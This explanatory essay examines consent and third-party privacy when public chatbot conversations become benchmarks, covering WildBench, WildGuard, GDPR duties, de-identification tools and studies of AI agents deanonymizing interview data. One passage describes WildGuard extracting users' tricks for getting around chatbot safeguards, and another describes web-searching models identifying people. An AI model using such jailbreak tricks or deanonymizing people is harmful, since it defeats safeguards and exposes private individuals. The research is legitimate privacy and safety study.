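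Researchers can fairly point out that they have long studied public posts without asking every author. A programmer who posts a link to a debugging session on a public forum has published it in any ordinary sense, but Nadia sent her link only to her husband, so that he could see what the chatbot said about Leila. A dataset taken from the link service itself includes both kinds of conversation. One built from links that people posted in public, with the address of each post, would at least exclude Nadia's.

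Consent also depends on the intended use. Deng and colleagues published counts, charts and lists of common words, which expose hardly anyone, and many ShareGPT users would probably not have minded. Their inference of consent is much too weak to justify publishing a test item, which reproduces the conversation itself.

By then ShareGPT had already influenced other datasets. Researchers trained Vicuna, an open chatbot, on ShareGPT conversations, including some that people had shared as links for their friends. They then put Vicuna on the website where they collected LMSYS-Chat-1M, and one version of it accounts for nearly half of that dataset's conversations.

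### From WildChat to WildBench

*WildBench* is the best-documented case of a public chat dataset becoming a benchmark. To find difficult tasks that people had really brought to a chatbot, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) started with WildChat's million conversations and discarded very short and very long queries, conversations of more than five turns, non-English text, and anything toxic. They also removed near-duplicate queries and kept only the last conversation from each device so that no one user would dominate.

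Three models from OpenAI and Anthropic then rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks. The researchers dropped those that all three rated easy and randomly sampled 1,500 of the rest. Human reviewers used short summaries by GPT-4-Turbo to help them remove nonsensical tasks, which left 1,024. Models drafted a checklist of five to ten questions for each task, and people reviewed it. A judge model follows the checklist when it scores a reply.

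Nadia's chat could have passed all of these filters. It is short, in English and not toxic, and a model might well rate it as hard. Her second message would become the task, and the checklist might include whether the reply respects Leila's wish for secrecy.

The WildChat team kept 14,743 conversations out of the public dataset and reserved them for WildBench, so that models would not train on the test items. This is good testing practice, but it makes the items harder to trace. If Nadia searched WildChat for her conversation, she would not find it and might conclude that nobody had used it, even though it could be among the examples anyone can browse on WildBench's website. An outside researcher would also have no public original to compare with the test item.

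Taken literally, the WildChat notice covers every step. It allowed publication and sharing with third parties, which would include sending the text to OpenAI and Anthropic for rating. It also allowed research, and using device details to limit each person to one item is a very harmless example of that. But a conversation gets more attention in a benchmark. Most chats in a collection of a million will never have a human reader. As one of 1,024 test items, Nadia's would be seen by reviewers, sent to the operator of each model under test, and sent again to the judge. Lin and colleagues had tested 40 models by the time they wrote the paper. Someone could accept the small chance of a stranger finding her chat in a huge file and still object to this much exposure.

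### From WildChat to safety datasets

WildBench excludes toxic conversations, while *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses them to train a moderation model that judges whether a prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused. Its training set has 86,759 items, including 1,888 real prompts from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, half of them labelled harmful. People who clicked the same "I Agree" button could therefore have had their prompts used either as challenging tasks in WildBench or as examples of harmful content in WildGuard.

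Sheahan and Carroll list WildGuard among the benchmarks made from WildChat, but the connection is indirect. The test set began as 1,725 pairs of synthetic prompts and replies. Software picked out suspicious queries from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and GPT-4 separated what each user wanted from the trick they had used to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The researchers then worked between two and seven of these tricks into invented requests. They did not need to reproduce anyone's message in the test, which removes most of the privacy problem, but a count of real conversations used would leave out the users' tricks entirely.

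### How far does "research use" stretch?

Users' agreement to research does not necessarily cover every reuse of their conversations, although many people who reuse these datasets cite it as if it did. Adversarial rewriting, commercial evaluation and model training may each fall outside that agreement for a different reason.

Users' consent comfortably covers the kind of rewriting that Rao and colleagues did. A trick for fooling a chatbot reveals little about the person who used it, and WildChat's users had also agreed to security uses. But suppose somebody rewrote Nadia's message so that she asked how to blackmail Leila over the diagnosis, then published it as a prompt derived from a real conversation. Nadia's permission to publish her message would not cover words she never wrote, particularly if her sister could recognise the remaining details. A benchmark that includes such rewrites should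 mark them as invented and remove the original's personal details.

WildChat's notice clearly allows commercial use, so its users have little reason to be surprised that OpenAI replayed their chats to compare its own models with its rivals'. It is harder to tell whether consent carries over when the wording is narrower. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replays 300 moments from 90 people's conversations to compare models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The conversations came from paid participants in China, many of them students, who knew that researchers might use their chats and ratings for research and analysis. Taking part counted as consent. An academic comparison of commercial products is still research, but if a company used the same items to choose a model for its shopping app, fewer participants would call that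 research.

The collectors had training in mind from the beginning. Ai2 used WildChat to train a chatbot called WildLlama, and Zheng and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 on parts of LMSYS-Chat-1M in the paper that introduced the dataset. WildChat's users had agreed to let their conversations be used to develop new products, and ShareLM's terms name model developers among the beneficiaries. If a dataset's users were told only about "research", their consent would cover training a model to answer a scientific question but not training one to sell.

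A licence cannot extend users' consent, because whoever releases a dataset can pass on only the permission that users gave them. Ai2 first released WildChat under its own ImpACT licences, while Empirical Economics of AI's *WildChat*, a catalogue entry still under review, lists the more permissive ODC-BY, which allows any use with attribution. WildChat's notice to users was broad enough to cover either licence. If it had been narrower, the change to ODC-BY would have offered downloaders uses that no user had agreed to.

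The more uses a consent notice covers, the less it looks like the specific consent that the GDPR requires. WildChat's broad wording helps its consent carry over to benchmarks in the ordinary sense, but it could undermine that consent in a European court. On balance, WildBench can reasonably claim the permission of the people who typed the conversations, because they knew about publication and wide reuse. A benchmark of ShareGPT conversations would have a poor claim, and making one from InVivoGPT would break a promise.

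Such differences are easily lost when datasets are merged. The ShareLM collection combines its own plugin's chats with WildChat, Chatbot Arena and several other datasets, totalling over 2.3 million conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues disclaim responsibility for the datasets they did not collect and ask users to check each dataset's licence. Their common format has a field for each conversation's source, which many collections lack, but they list no field for what the person who wrote it agreed to.

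### Coding sessions

Consent will be more complicated for the public collections of agents' work that Sheahan and Carroll want. ShareLM's plugin works on chat pages in a browser, but many coding agents run elsewhere. A session may also contain things the user has no right to share. A programmer can donate her own instructions, but her employer may own the code, her colleagues' names may appear in its history, and a command may print a password. Reviewing a session within 24 hours is also less realistic when the agent has produced thousands of lines.

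A public dataset would most safely start with sessions in which people worked on code that was already public, provided that they gave permission and the sessions were checked for passwords and private messages. But these sessions would underrepresent what people do at work, which is much of what a test of coding agents is supposed to measure.

### Records that travel with the data

In 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should have a datasheet, a document in which its makers answer standard questions about how they collected the data and how others should use it. Some questions are about consent: whether people knew about the collection, whether and in what words they agreed to it, and whether they can withdraw consent. Datasheets work for benchmarks as well as training sets. But they are voluntary, and each describes a whole dataset, so it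 cannot show that one item in a merged collection came with narrower permission than another.

Records also become less reliable as people copy data. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI datasets, examined more than 1,800 text datasets used for training. On popular hosting sites, licence information was missing over 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. A later audit looked at whether website owners allowed AI companies to collect their pages. Neither audit covered what chatbot users had agreed to, which is usually harder to find than a licence.

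Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons launched in 2024, lets software read some of this information. It has standard fields for a dataset's creator, licence and files, and an extension for how the data was collected and whether it contains sensitive information. It can also describe test data. A program could use it to reject a dataset whose licence forbids commercial use, if someone filled in the licence field correctly.

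The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template for the summary, from July 2025, includes a section on whether they trained on users' interactions with their products. The summary does not cover test data, but the Act also requires technical documentation on data for "training, testing and validation", including where the data came from, and regulators can request this documentation. A company could therefore have to tell the EU's AI Office about a benchmark made from users' chats without having to tell the users.

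California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the datasets used to train a generative AI system, including their sources and whether they contain personal information. The law defines training to include testing and validation by the developer, so a company that tests its model on WildBench or on its own users' chats should arguably include those data in the summary. University researchers who publish a benchmark but offer no model have no such duty.

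Neither law requires a company to state what permission came with each conversation. Nadia could read both disclosures and learn at most that a company used "user interactions" somewhere.

### A record for one test item

A useful record has to stay with the individual item. Suppose Nadia had used a free chatbot run by a university, and another team later made a test item from her second message. The item's record might look like this (all details are invented).

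| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Item** | Confidentiality test, item 417, version 2 |
| **Source** | University chatbot, public website, no account |
| **Consent text** | "We may publish your chats. Others may use them for research and to test AI models, including commercial ones." Copy of the full screen attached |
| **Consent date and action** | February 3, 2026; user pressed "I agree", with nothing selected in advance |
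| **Permitted uses** | Research, and testing by universities and companies |
| **Uses not covered** | Model training; adversarial rewriting under the user's name or story |
| **Third parties** | One: the user's sister, with health information; nobody asked her |
| **Edits** | February 20: removed names. March 9: changed the illness and the workplace, and deleted everything after the second user message |
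| **Parent record** | Conversation 88213, dataset release 1.2; held back from the public files |
| **Later copies** | Two derived benchmarks, with contacts for each |
| **Withdrawal contact** | The university's data office; the user proves authorship with a code she received at the end of the chat |

The parent record needs to exist even if the conversation itself is private. Otherwise, as with WildBench, nobody outside can connect the item with its origin. The code solves a practical problem for services that have no accounts. ShareLM similarly gives each user a random identifier to include when they ask for their conversations to be removed. The entry for later copies is most likely to be out of date, because it depends on strangers reporting the copies they make.

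Few teams could fill in every row for an existing dataset, but a team starting now could record most of them automatically. The exact date, the original illness and the list of edits would help someone identify Leila, so the team should publish only the permitted uses, the type of edits and the withdrawal contact. It should keep the rest in a restricted file that the data office can consult when Nadia writes.

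## What is owed to people named in someone else's chat?

Nadia can let a company, or the whole world, read what she typed about herself, but not what she typed about Leila, who told her about the multiple sclerosis in confidence and has never seen the chat. People can only consent to give up their own claims, and the claim to keep this illness private is Leila's. Her claim would remain even if Nadia read a perfect consent screen and understood every word.

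Researchers call this interdependent privacy, because each person's privacy depends partly on what others reveal. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes chatbot users who disclosed details about friends and relatives without their knowledge. The same thing happens when a manager asks how to word a warning to a colleague, or a wife asks whether her husband's temper is normal. Some users, such as doctors, also owe confidentiality to the people they discuss. Agreeing to a chatbot's terms doesn't remove that duty, so a benchmark built on patient notes that a doctor pasted in would rely on permission the doctor was not free to give.

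Researchers who work with public chats often rely on the user's consent. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) justifies its analysis of WildChat by citing "users' explicit consent" and the urgency of finding out what people do with chatbots. That is reasonable for stories about invented characters, but a chat like Nadia's also requires permission from the people named in it.

### A minister, a colleague and a sister

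A company's obligations to people named in a chat depend on who they are and why they appear. If a user asks how a government minister voted on a tax bill, nobody needs the minister's permission to use the question as a test. Replacing the name would also ruin the test, because the answer depends on who the minister is. This freedom covers only the minister's public role, so it does not extend to a rumour about the minister's health, and still less to information about the minister's daughter.

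Private people often appear only in passing, as when a user asks for an email to Tom moving a meeting to Thursday. Tom has little at stake, and a test works just as well if his name is changed. But a passing mention can reveal more. In one WildChat conversation quoted in *Trust No Bot*, the user pasted in a work message that named a business contact and the figure he had agreed to in a negotiation.

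Leila's position is different because her health is the subject of the conversation. Deleting her name helps only a little, since the rest of the text is still about her. She has the strongest claim to be left out of anything strangers can read.

People whose conduct is being discussed have a more complicated claim. If a woman asks a chatbot whether her husband is abusing her, he can't be entitled to veto the question, and asking for his permission could put her in danger. But he is a private person facing an accusation he has had no chance to answer, so he is owed protection from public exposure. Protecting people from exposure without giving them a veto is a good standard for most third parties, because it doesn't require anyone to contact them.

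### What chats disclose about other people

For *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues sampled 5,000 English-language WildChat conversations, one per IP address, and compared them with 1,000 from ShareGPT. They ran a commercial detector for names, email addresses and similar details, and had GPT-4 label each WildChat conversation's task and any sensitive topics. The detector found personal details in over 70% of the WildChat queries, even though WildChat's makers had already removed some. Almost 15% touched on sensitive topics that such detectors don't look for, like drug use or sexual preferences. Personal details also appeared in tasks where users might not expect to reveal any, including 48% of translation requests. ShareGPT had a broadly similar mix of details.

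The 70% figure is a poor guide to how often people expose each other. Most of the detected items were names of people and organisations, and a large share of WildChat is requests for stories, which are full of invented names.

Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Confessions*, studied 100,342 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot had shared through public links. They ran a language model on their own computers to check only the users' messages for private information, ignoring information about public figures. It flagged a privacy problem in 8.1% of the conversations. This is much lower than 70% mainly because the study counted private information and not every name. The 8.1% is probably too low. When three experts checked 200 conversations, the model had missed 31 of the 100 that they considered a problem. The sample also contained only chats that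 people had been willing to share.

In the longer conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the final quarter of the user's messages, compared with 12% to 15% in each of the other quarters. Users may grow more trusting as they go on, or they may need to give specifics to get a useful answer. The figure comes from 407 long conversations with at least one problem, so it may not apply to a chat as short as Nadia's, which contains the diagnosis in its first message. For long chats, an easy precaution is to replay from an earlier message, which would leave out many of the disclosures, though testers would then learn little about how models behave late in a long conversation.

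Neither study measures how much users reveal about others. Mireshghallah and colleagues explain that it would be very hard to tell whether a name in a story belongs to a real person the user knows. Mollaeefar and colleagues counted 1,492 disclosures of names, but this total mixes users' own names with other people's. Their categories for family details and minors don't separate users from other people either, since the minor may be the user. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) extracts only what WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M users revealed about themselves, because the other people in these chats are so often fictional. This makes the data cleaner but leaves third parties uncounted.

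*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) classified over 500,000 health conversations from January 2026 by whose health they concerned. Questions about symptoms and conditions made up nearly a fifth of the sample, and one in seven of these was asked on behalf of somebody else, such as a child, an ageing parent or a partner. That amounts to roughly 14,000 conversations about another person's symptoms or illness.

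*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) similarly distinguishes between users' own health and other people's in 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Depending on the country, between 46% and 64% were about the user's own health. The rest included some in which it was unclear whose health was being discussed. In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations concerned a dependent, compared with 1% of men's. The gap was smaller in Brazil and Pakistan, and there was no gap in India. In Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a benchmark of women's health chats would therefore contain more information about dependents than one of men's.

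These studies cover only health, and they identify the person a question is about, not everyone it mentions. The nearest general figure comes from Karnam and colleagues, who found information about family or friends in 12.8% of turns (a turn is one user message and its reply). It is unclear whether that is 12.8% of all turns or of the 22% that contained any personal data, which would be about 2.8% of all turns. Even the lower share would be about 23,000 turns in a collection of 825,000. No study has reported how often chats describe another person's misconduct.

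### Doesn't everyone talk about other people?

Asking for consent from people named in a chat may seem unnecessary, since people discuss their relatives all the time without asking them. Nadia could have described Leila's illness to a friend, a nurse or a helpline, and few would call that wrong. Much good advice depends on such talk, and a rule against it would most harm people who need help with somebody who frightens them. The GDPR allows for it by exempting what individuals do in their purely personal or household lives. On this view, the company doesn't need Leila's permission to have the question, because Nadia didn't need permission to type it.

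The first half of this argument is right, but the second doesn't follow. The GDPR's exemption covers Nadia but not the company that runs the chatbot. Permission to talk about someone also depends on who is listening, which is the main idea of contextual integrity. *CIDER* (2026), a dataset on which disclosures people consider acceptable, includes a teenager who messages their father about a best friend's traumatic experience and a woman who posts about her best friend's relationship trouble on Facebook. Most people would probably forgive the teenager much more readily, although the trauma is the more serious secret.

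Publishing Nadia's chat as a test item would let the parents at Leila's school read her request for advice. Replaying the chat privately, with only software grading the result, adds hardly anyone to the audience and is close to the ordinary talk that nobody objects to. If staff read the item, a few strangers see it too, which matters more if one of them lives in the town. The argument from ordinary talk is therefore fairly persuasive for a brief private test, but it offers almost no support for publication.

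### What a non-user can ask for

Under Article 14 of the EU's GDPR, a company that gets Leila's information from Nadia must tell Leila who it is, what information it holds, where it got it, why it wants it and what rights she has. It must normally do this within a month, or by the time it first discloses the data to anyone else if that is sooner. Unless an exception applies, a team that published the chat would therefore have to inform Leila by the day of publication.

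There are four exceptions. A company need not inform people if they already have the information, if a law specifically provides for the company to obtain the data, or if professional secrecy requires silence. The fourth exception, the important one for chatbots, applies when informing people would be impossible, take disproportionate effort, or seriously impair the purpose of the processing. The regulation mentions scientific research in particular. A company that relies on this exception must still protect people's interests, for example by publishing a general notice.

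The exception makes sense for a million replayed chats. To inform Leila, the company would have to work out who she is, which de-identification is meant to prevent, and then write to tell her that her sister had told a chatbot about her illness. That letter could do more damage than the test. The exception is much harder to justify for a public benchmark of a thousand hand-picked items. Where the team can still reach the users, it could ask them to check with the people they described, and drop the chat if they would rather not.

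Anthropic's Non-User Privacy Policy serves as a general notice to people who have never used Claude. The document it replaced, *Notice On Model Training* (2024), listed only the public internet and datasets from other businesses as sources. As of December 2026, Anthropic also lists some of its users' conversations, so a non-user can learn that the training material may include information about them from a friend's chats. They can request access, correction or deletion, or object. Where the GDPR applies, Anthropic aims to answer within a month, but it can take up to two more for complex requests and may refuse if it has a lawful reason. The policy describes deletion as covering data "collected from you", which, read literally, excludes Leila because Anthropic collected her data from Nadia. The GDPR's right to erasure isn't limited to data collected directly from the person it concerns.

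Exercising these rights is harder than the policy suggests. Anthropic says on its help page that it does not link personal data in its training material to particular individuals, which limits its ability to find one person's data. It asks people worried about Claude's answers to send details such as a screenshot and the prompt, but Leila has neither.

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* also lets people without an account make requests. OpenAI weighs, among other things, whether the person has a public role, how sensitive the information is, and whether they were a child at the time. All but the last would help Leila's request. But the request only stops information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses, and OpenAI asks for proof of identity and links to chats in which the information appeared. If OpenAI used Nadia's conversation as a private test item,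 the test would produce no public response for Leila to link to.

OpenAI handles many requests from its own users. According to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), it received 751,976 deletion requests in 2024 and denied 12,728, or 1.7%. It does not count requests from non-users separately. One reason it gives for denying requests is that it couldn't verify the account, and Leila doesn't have one.

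The biggest difficulty for the woman named in the chat is that she doesn't know it exists, so she has no reason to object. She could write to every chatbot company and ask whether it holds anything about her. But once a company has removed her name, it can reply that it can't tell which data are hers, and the GDPR does not oblige it to collect more information to find out. To help it search, she would have to say that she is a primary-school teacher with multiple sclerosis and a sister called Nadia, which would give the company the secret she wanted to protect, now linked to her name.

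A better search tool would create other dangers. If Leila could find every chat about her, so could a violent husband who wanted to know whether his wife had asked for help. The GDPR limits the right to a copy of one's data where providing it would harm other people, so a company would have good reason to refuse him, but it would find it very hard to tell his request from Leila's. Since rights that depend on a request do so little for third parties, most of their protection has to come from whoever builds the test.

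### Four ways to protect Leila

A benchmark team can leave the chat out, replace the names, rewrite the scenario or keep the item private. The table shows how each option would affect Nadia's first message (the wording is invented).

| Remedy | What the new model receives | Who might recognise Leila |
|---|---|---|
| **Exclude the chat** | Nothing | Nobody |
| **Replace names** | "My younger sister Sara has MS. She teaches at the primary school here and hasn't told anyone else in the family." | Colleagues, neighbours and relatives |
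| **Rewrite the scenario** | "My older brother has Crohn's disease. He works in a warehouse and hasn't told anyone else in the family." | Almost nobody, though Nadia might recognise her own question |
| **Keep the item private** | Nadia's message without the names | Staff or contractors who happen to know the family |

Exclusion protects Leila best but makes the benchmark least realistic. It can bias the measured failure rate, just as leaving out users who refuse can. More seriously, it would remove some failures altogether, such as a model encouraging a user to betray a sister's confidence. *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests whether models protect other people's information, and a realistic version of it would need the chats that exclusion removes. Exclusion also depends on finding those chats, and the model used by Mollaeefar and colleagues missed nearly a third of the conversations with privacy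 problems.

Replacing names reduces realism very little if the new names are plausible, but crude replacements reduce it more. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined donated ChatGPT histories in which software had replaced names and places with placeholders such as PERSON and LOCATION. A new model could easily take a message full of capitalised placeholders for a test. A substitute name should also suggest a similar background to the original, in case this affects the advice.

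The protection is weak, however, when the person is the subject of the chat. Replacing names is enough for Tom and his Thursday meeting, but Leila's colleagues could still recognize her from the other details. Even after the software had run, Zaman and Hoque's model rated 3.6% of 179,057 conversations as a high or extreme privacy risk. King and colleagues found that of the six developers they studied, only Microsoft said it removed names and similar details from chats before training.

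Rewriting can make an item safe enough to publish, but the result is no longer something a user wrote. A careless change can also alter what counts as a good answer. If the rewriter gave the brother epilepsy and a job driving a bus, the model would have to consider his passengers, and keeping his secret might be wrong. The team should therefore decide what the item tests, in this case respect for a confidence within a family, and change everything else that could identify Leila. It could then run several models privately on both versions and publish the new one only if the scores were similar. People can do this for a thousand items but not a hundred thousand, so rewriting suits a fixed benchmark better than a forecast of how often a model will fail.

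Keeping the item private preserves almost all the realism, including Nadia's spelling and her way of getting to the point, but outsiders can't check the test. Leila also has to rely on the security of a company she has never dealt with, and the image leak of September 2026 showed that such security can fail.

Companies that only want statistics can protect people more thoroughly. Costa-Gomes and colleagues removed identifying details, had a model summarise each conversation in English, and analysed only the summaries. A summary such as "user asks how to support a sibling with a chronic illness" doesn't identify anyone, but it can't replace Nadia's message in a replay because it doesn't contain her words.

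It would probably be best for Leila if the team replayed the chat privately, without names, and then promptly deleted it. If the team wants to publish the item, it should rewrite the scenario first. If rewriting would spoil the test, the team should leave the chat out.

### Children who never opened an account

Age limits apply only to users, so an adult can still describe a baby in a chat. In the Copilot study, 6.8% of conversations about symptoms were questions about infant and child health.

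Mollaeefar and colleagues gave any information involving a minor their highest sensitivity score, and treated it as a critical risk if the shared chat contained actual details. That caution is justified, because a child can neither agree to the disclosure nor judge how it may harm them later. A parent can usually decide for a young child, though a teacher or an aunt cannot. But a father who lets a researcher publish his questions about his six-year-old's bed-wetting is also deciding for the teenager who may find them.

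Children's cases still belong in private tests, because leaving them out could hide some of the most dangerous errors. A company should check what its model tells a parent whose baby has a fever, but it has no good reason to publish that parent's words when it could write a fictional case instead.

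## Does removing identifying details make consent unnecessary?

Companies and researchers often answer questions about consent by saying that they have de-identified the conversations, but de-identified text can still point to a person, as Nadia's chat points to Leila. De-identification would be a strong answer if nobody could trace the conversations to a person. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a company could replay or even publish such conversations without a legal basis, and American research rules impose much lighter requirements on a study whose data identify nobody.

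Anonymising a chat also counts as using it. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted on July 7, 2026, a company needs a legal basis to do this and, if the chat mentions an illness, an exception to the ban on using health data. It can normally rely on whatever justified its earlier use of the chat if the purpose is the same. Answering Nadia and building a benchmark are different purposes, so the company would probably have to justify the anonymisation separately. If it relies on legitimate interests, anonymising the chats immediately and deleting the originals would count in its favour.

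### What counts as anonymous

Under the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation, a person is identifiable if somebody could distinguish them from other people, and so treat them differently, using means "reasonably likely to be used". Data can count as anonymous if the chance of this is insignificant in practice, even if it is not zero. A person can be identifiable without being named. For example, if many people on a street are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one is doing both, that combination identifies the person. The Board took comments on the draft until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), so the final version may differ.

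Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "I'm a harbour pilot in Port Ellery. On March 3 I brought a tanker in after three drinks. Nothing happened, but should I report myself?" A harbour pilot guides ships into port. The message contains no name, email address or account number, but a small port may employ only two or three pilots.

The EDPB proposes three tests for data like these. Data pass one of them, No Record Isolation, if they contain no combination of details that is unique to one person. The pilot's message fails, because nobody else in the dataset is likely to have the same job in the same town. Most long conversations would probably fail too, since they accumulate details that few other users share.

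The data pass the No Linkage test if nobody can match them to information about the same person held elsewhere. Ship-tracking websites record when tankers arrive, and the port's site may name its pilots. Someone with the duty roster could identify the pilot from the date alone.

The No Inference test is whether a reader could draw a conclusion that is both specific and meaningful. A specific conclusion is about one identifiable person. A meaningful one could affect that person's rights or interests and depends on the data rather than on general knowledge. In the EDPB's example, guessing that Connor likes green because green is a popular colour is specific but not meaningful. Concluding that a particular pilot drank before bringing in a tanker is both, and he could lose his licence over it.

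Data that pass all three tests are anonymous, and data that fail one may still be anonymous if nobody who could obtain them is reasonably likely to identify anyone. The law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) points out that the same dataset can therefore be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. The pilot's chat might be anonymous for a research institute abroad that keeps it on a secure server and knows nobody at the port, but it would not be on a public website, where the harbour master could read it. The EDPB includes friends, colleagues and neighbours among the people to consider, and warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify someone.

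If a company replays its own users' chats and keeps the original conversations, it could search them for one sentence from the de-identified copy and find the account. The copy is therefore still personal data, both for the company and for a contractor who grades replies on its behalf. The EDPB also says that companies should not call data "de-identified" if people remain identifiable, which would rule out much of the industry's current use of the word.

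Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, uses a "motivated intruder" test. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the intruder as a competent person who wants to identify someone in the released data and will use any publicly available resource. Such a person would look up the tankers that arrived on March 3, then the port's pilots, and would probably be left with two or three names at most. A benchmark team could run this test by giving a few capable people a sample of items and time to search. But an intruder who relies on public sources may fail to identify someone a neighbour would recognise.

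### How software removes details

The simplest tools for removing identifying details search for text with a predictable form, such as an email address or a card number. Names have no such form, so most tools also use a model trained to recognise them. Microsoft's free toolkit Presidio combines the two methods, as *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) explains.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter relies on a trained model alone. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model small enough to run on a laptop. It reads a text once and estimates whether each word or part of a word belongs to one of eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, dates, web addresses, account numbers, and passwords or other secrets. A second step turns these estimates into complete phrases to remove. The filter has no category for jobs or illnesses,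 so it would leave "harbour pilot" and "multiple sclerosis" in place even if it worked perfectly. OpenAI says the filter does not guarantee anonymity.

Privacy Filter found 98% of the personal details in its main benchmark of invented documents, but it did much worse on some short test sentences. When a phrase such as "my home address is" came before the detail, it found 99% of names but only 41% of addresses. Without such a clue, it found 21% of addresses. In a similar test across all categories, it found 96% of the details in English and between about 72% and 82% in eleven other languages.

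A tool that finds 98% of identifying details can still miss some in a long conversation. If it finds each detail with probability *r*, and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of *k* details is 1 − *r*^*k*. With *r* at 98% and 20 details, that chance is 33%. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) reports that, in a test on criminal case files, Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of cases and Presidio in 71.3%. A tool that used GPT-5.4 to replace names with false ones missed at least one in 22.8%. The researchers were comparing these tools with their own, which they had refined for such files, but that alone can't explain the wide gap between 98% and these results.

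De-identification can also miss personal details in conversations. A provider of online mathematics tutoring used Presidio to clean its chat transcripts before sharing them, but *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found 201 messages that still contained such details, including 159 names.

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the filter on 32 datasets in 14 languages. The filter beat Presidio on the datasets made to test privacy tools, but was much better at finding email addresses and phone numbers than names and postal addresses. On invented medical questions, it found 82% of the details, compared with 95% for the older general model GPT-4o. Only about a third of what it removed there counted as correct, partly because the dataset labels only the details of the person asking the question, so removing a sister's name counts as a mistake. OpenAI reports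 that further training on a tenth of this dataset raised the filter's combined score for accuracy and coverage from 55% to 96%. For a chatbot company, that higher score would mean worse privacy, because the filter would be learning to leave the details of people like Leila in the text.

People also disagree about which details to remove. In *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), 85 volunteers marked what they would remove from a set of documents. They matched the researchers' labels for 89.4% of the details that should always be removed, such as passwords, but for only 47.7% of those that depend on context. The pilot's job and town are details that depend on context. The researchers also tested 35 models on 200 documents. The strongest general models averaged 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Privacy Filter scored 0.58.

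A language model can also rewrite the whole conversation. Zaman and Hoque had a model replace names and indirect clues in ChatGPT conversations about health, with instructions to preserve the medical context, emotional tone and phrasing. This could turn the harbour pilot into a crane operator, whereas a tool that only deletes names would leave the job unchanged. *RAT-Bench* (2026) compares anonymisation tools by how well an AI attacker can still work out who a text describes. Tools based on language models gave the best balance between privacy and usefulness, but they needed more computing power. Even they often left enough indirect clues to identify someone.

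### What AI models can work out

Until recently, most de-identified text was fairly safe because tracing it took an expert many hours. AI agents that search the web have made tracing much easier, and a public Anthropic dataset soon became an example. In December 2025, the company published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI. The interviewees included 125 scientists, and Anthropic had removed some identifying details.

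Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 scientists who had mentioned published work in interviews and used a web-searching model to look for that work. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify people from the same interviews and from profiles on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, used the interviews and some ordinary ChatGPT conversations from which they had removed names, email addresses and file paths.

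| Study | Material | Attempted | Identified | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Scientists' interviews | 24 of 125 | 6 matched to specific published works | Li checked the matches by hand; a co-written paper does not always single out the interviewee |
| Lermen and colleagues | Scientists' interviews | 33 | 9, plus 2 apparent errors | The researchers could not fully confirm the matches |
| Ko and colleagues | Scientists' interviews | The scientists' part of the dataset | 6 | These may be the same people Li found |
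| Lermen and colleagues | Hacker News profiles with names and links removed | 338 | 226, plus 25 errors | All the users had once linked to their LinkedIn pages |
| Ko and colleagues | ChatGPT conversations | 30 conversations | 1 person | The chats came from a group of at most 12 possible users |

These figures do not give the risk for a typical chatbot user. Scientists describe projects that later appear in print under their names, which makes them unusually easy to find. The Hacker News users had not tried to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify. The ChatGPT result is closest to a benchmark, and it shows that removing names can fail on ordinary chats. But one person from 30 conversations is too little to estimate a rate, particularly as the researchers selected those conversations from 1,916 sessions for their private content.

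Chats are also riskier than they look because the chatbot asks questions. Somebody who mentions a sore knee to a search engine reveals little, but a chatbot may ask how it happened, and the answer may include the sport, the club and the weekend of the injury. Li noticed that follow-up questions in the interviews, too, drew out the details that made a project recognisable.

In the ChatGPT experiment, the agent could combine clues from all 30 conversations. A benchmark that keeps only one chat per person gives an intruder fewer clues. Removing account names is not enough to prevent a person's chats from being linked, since *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used scrambled IP addresses to link WildChat conversations that probably came from the same user.

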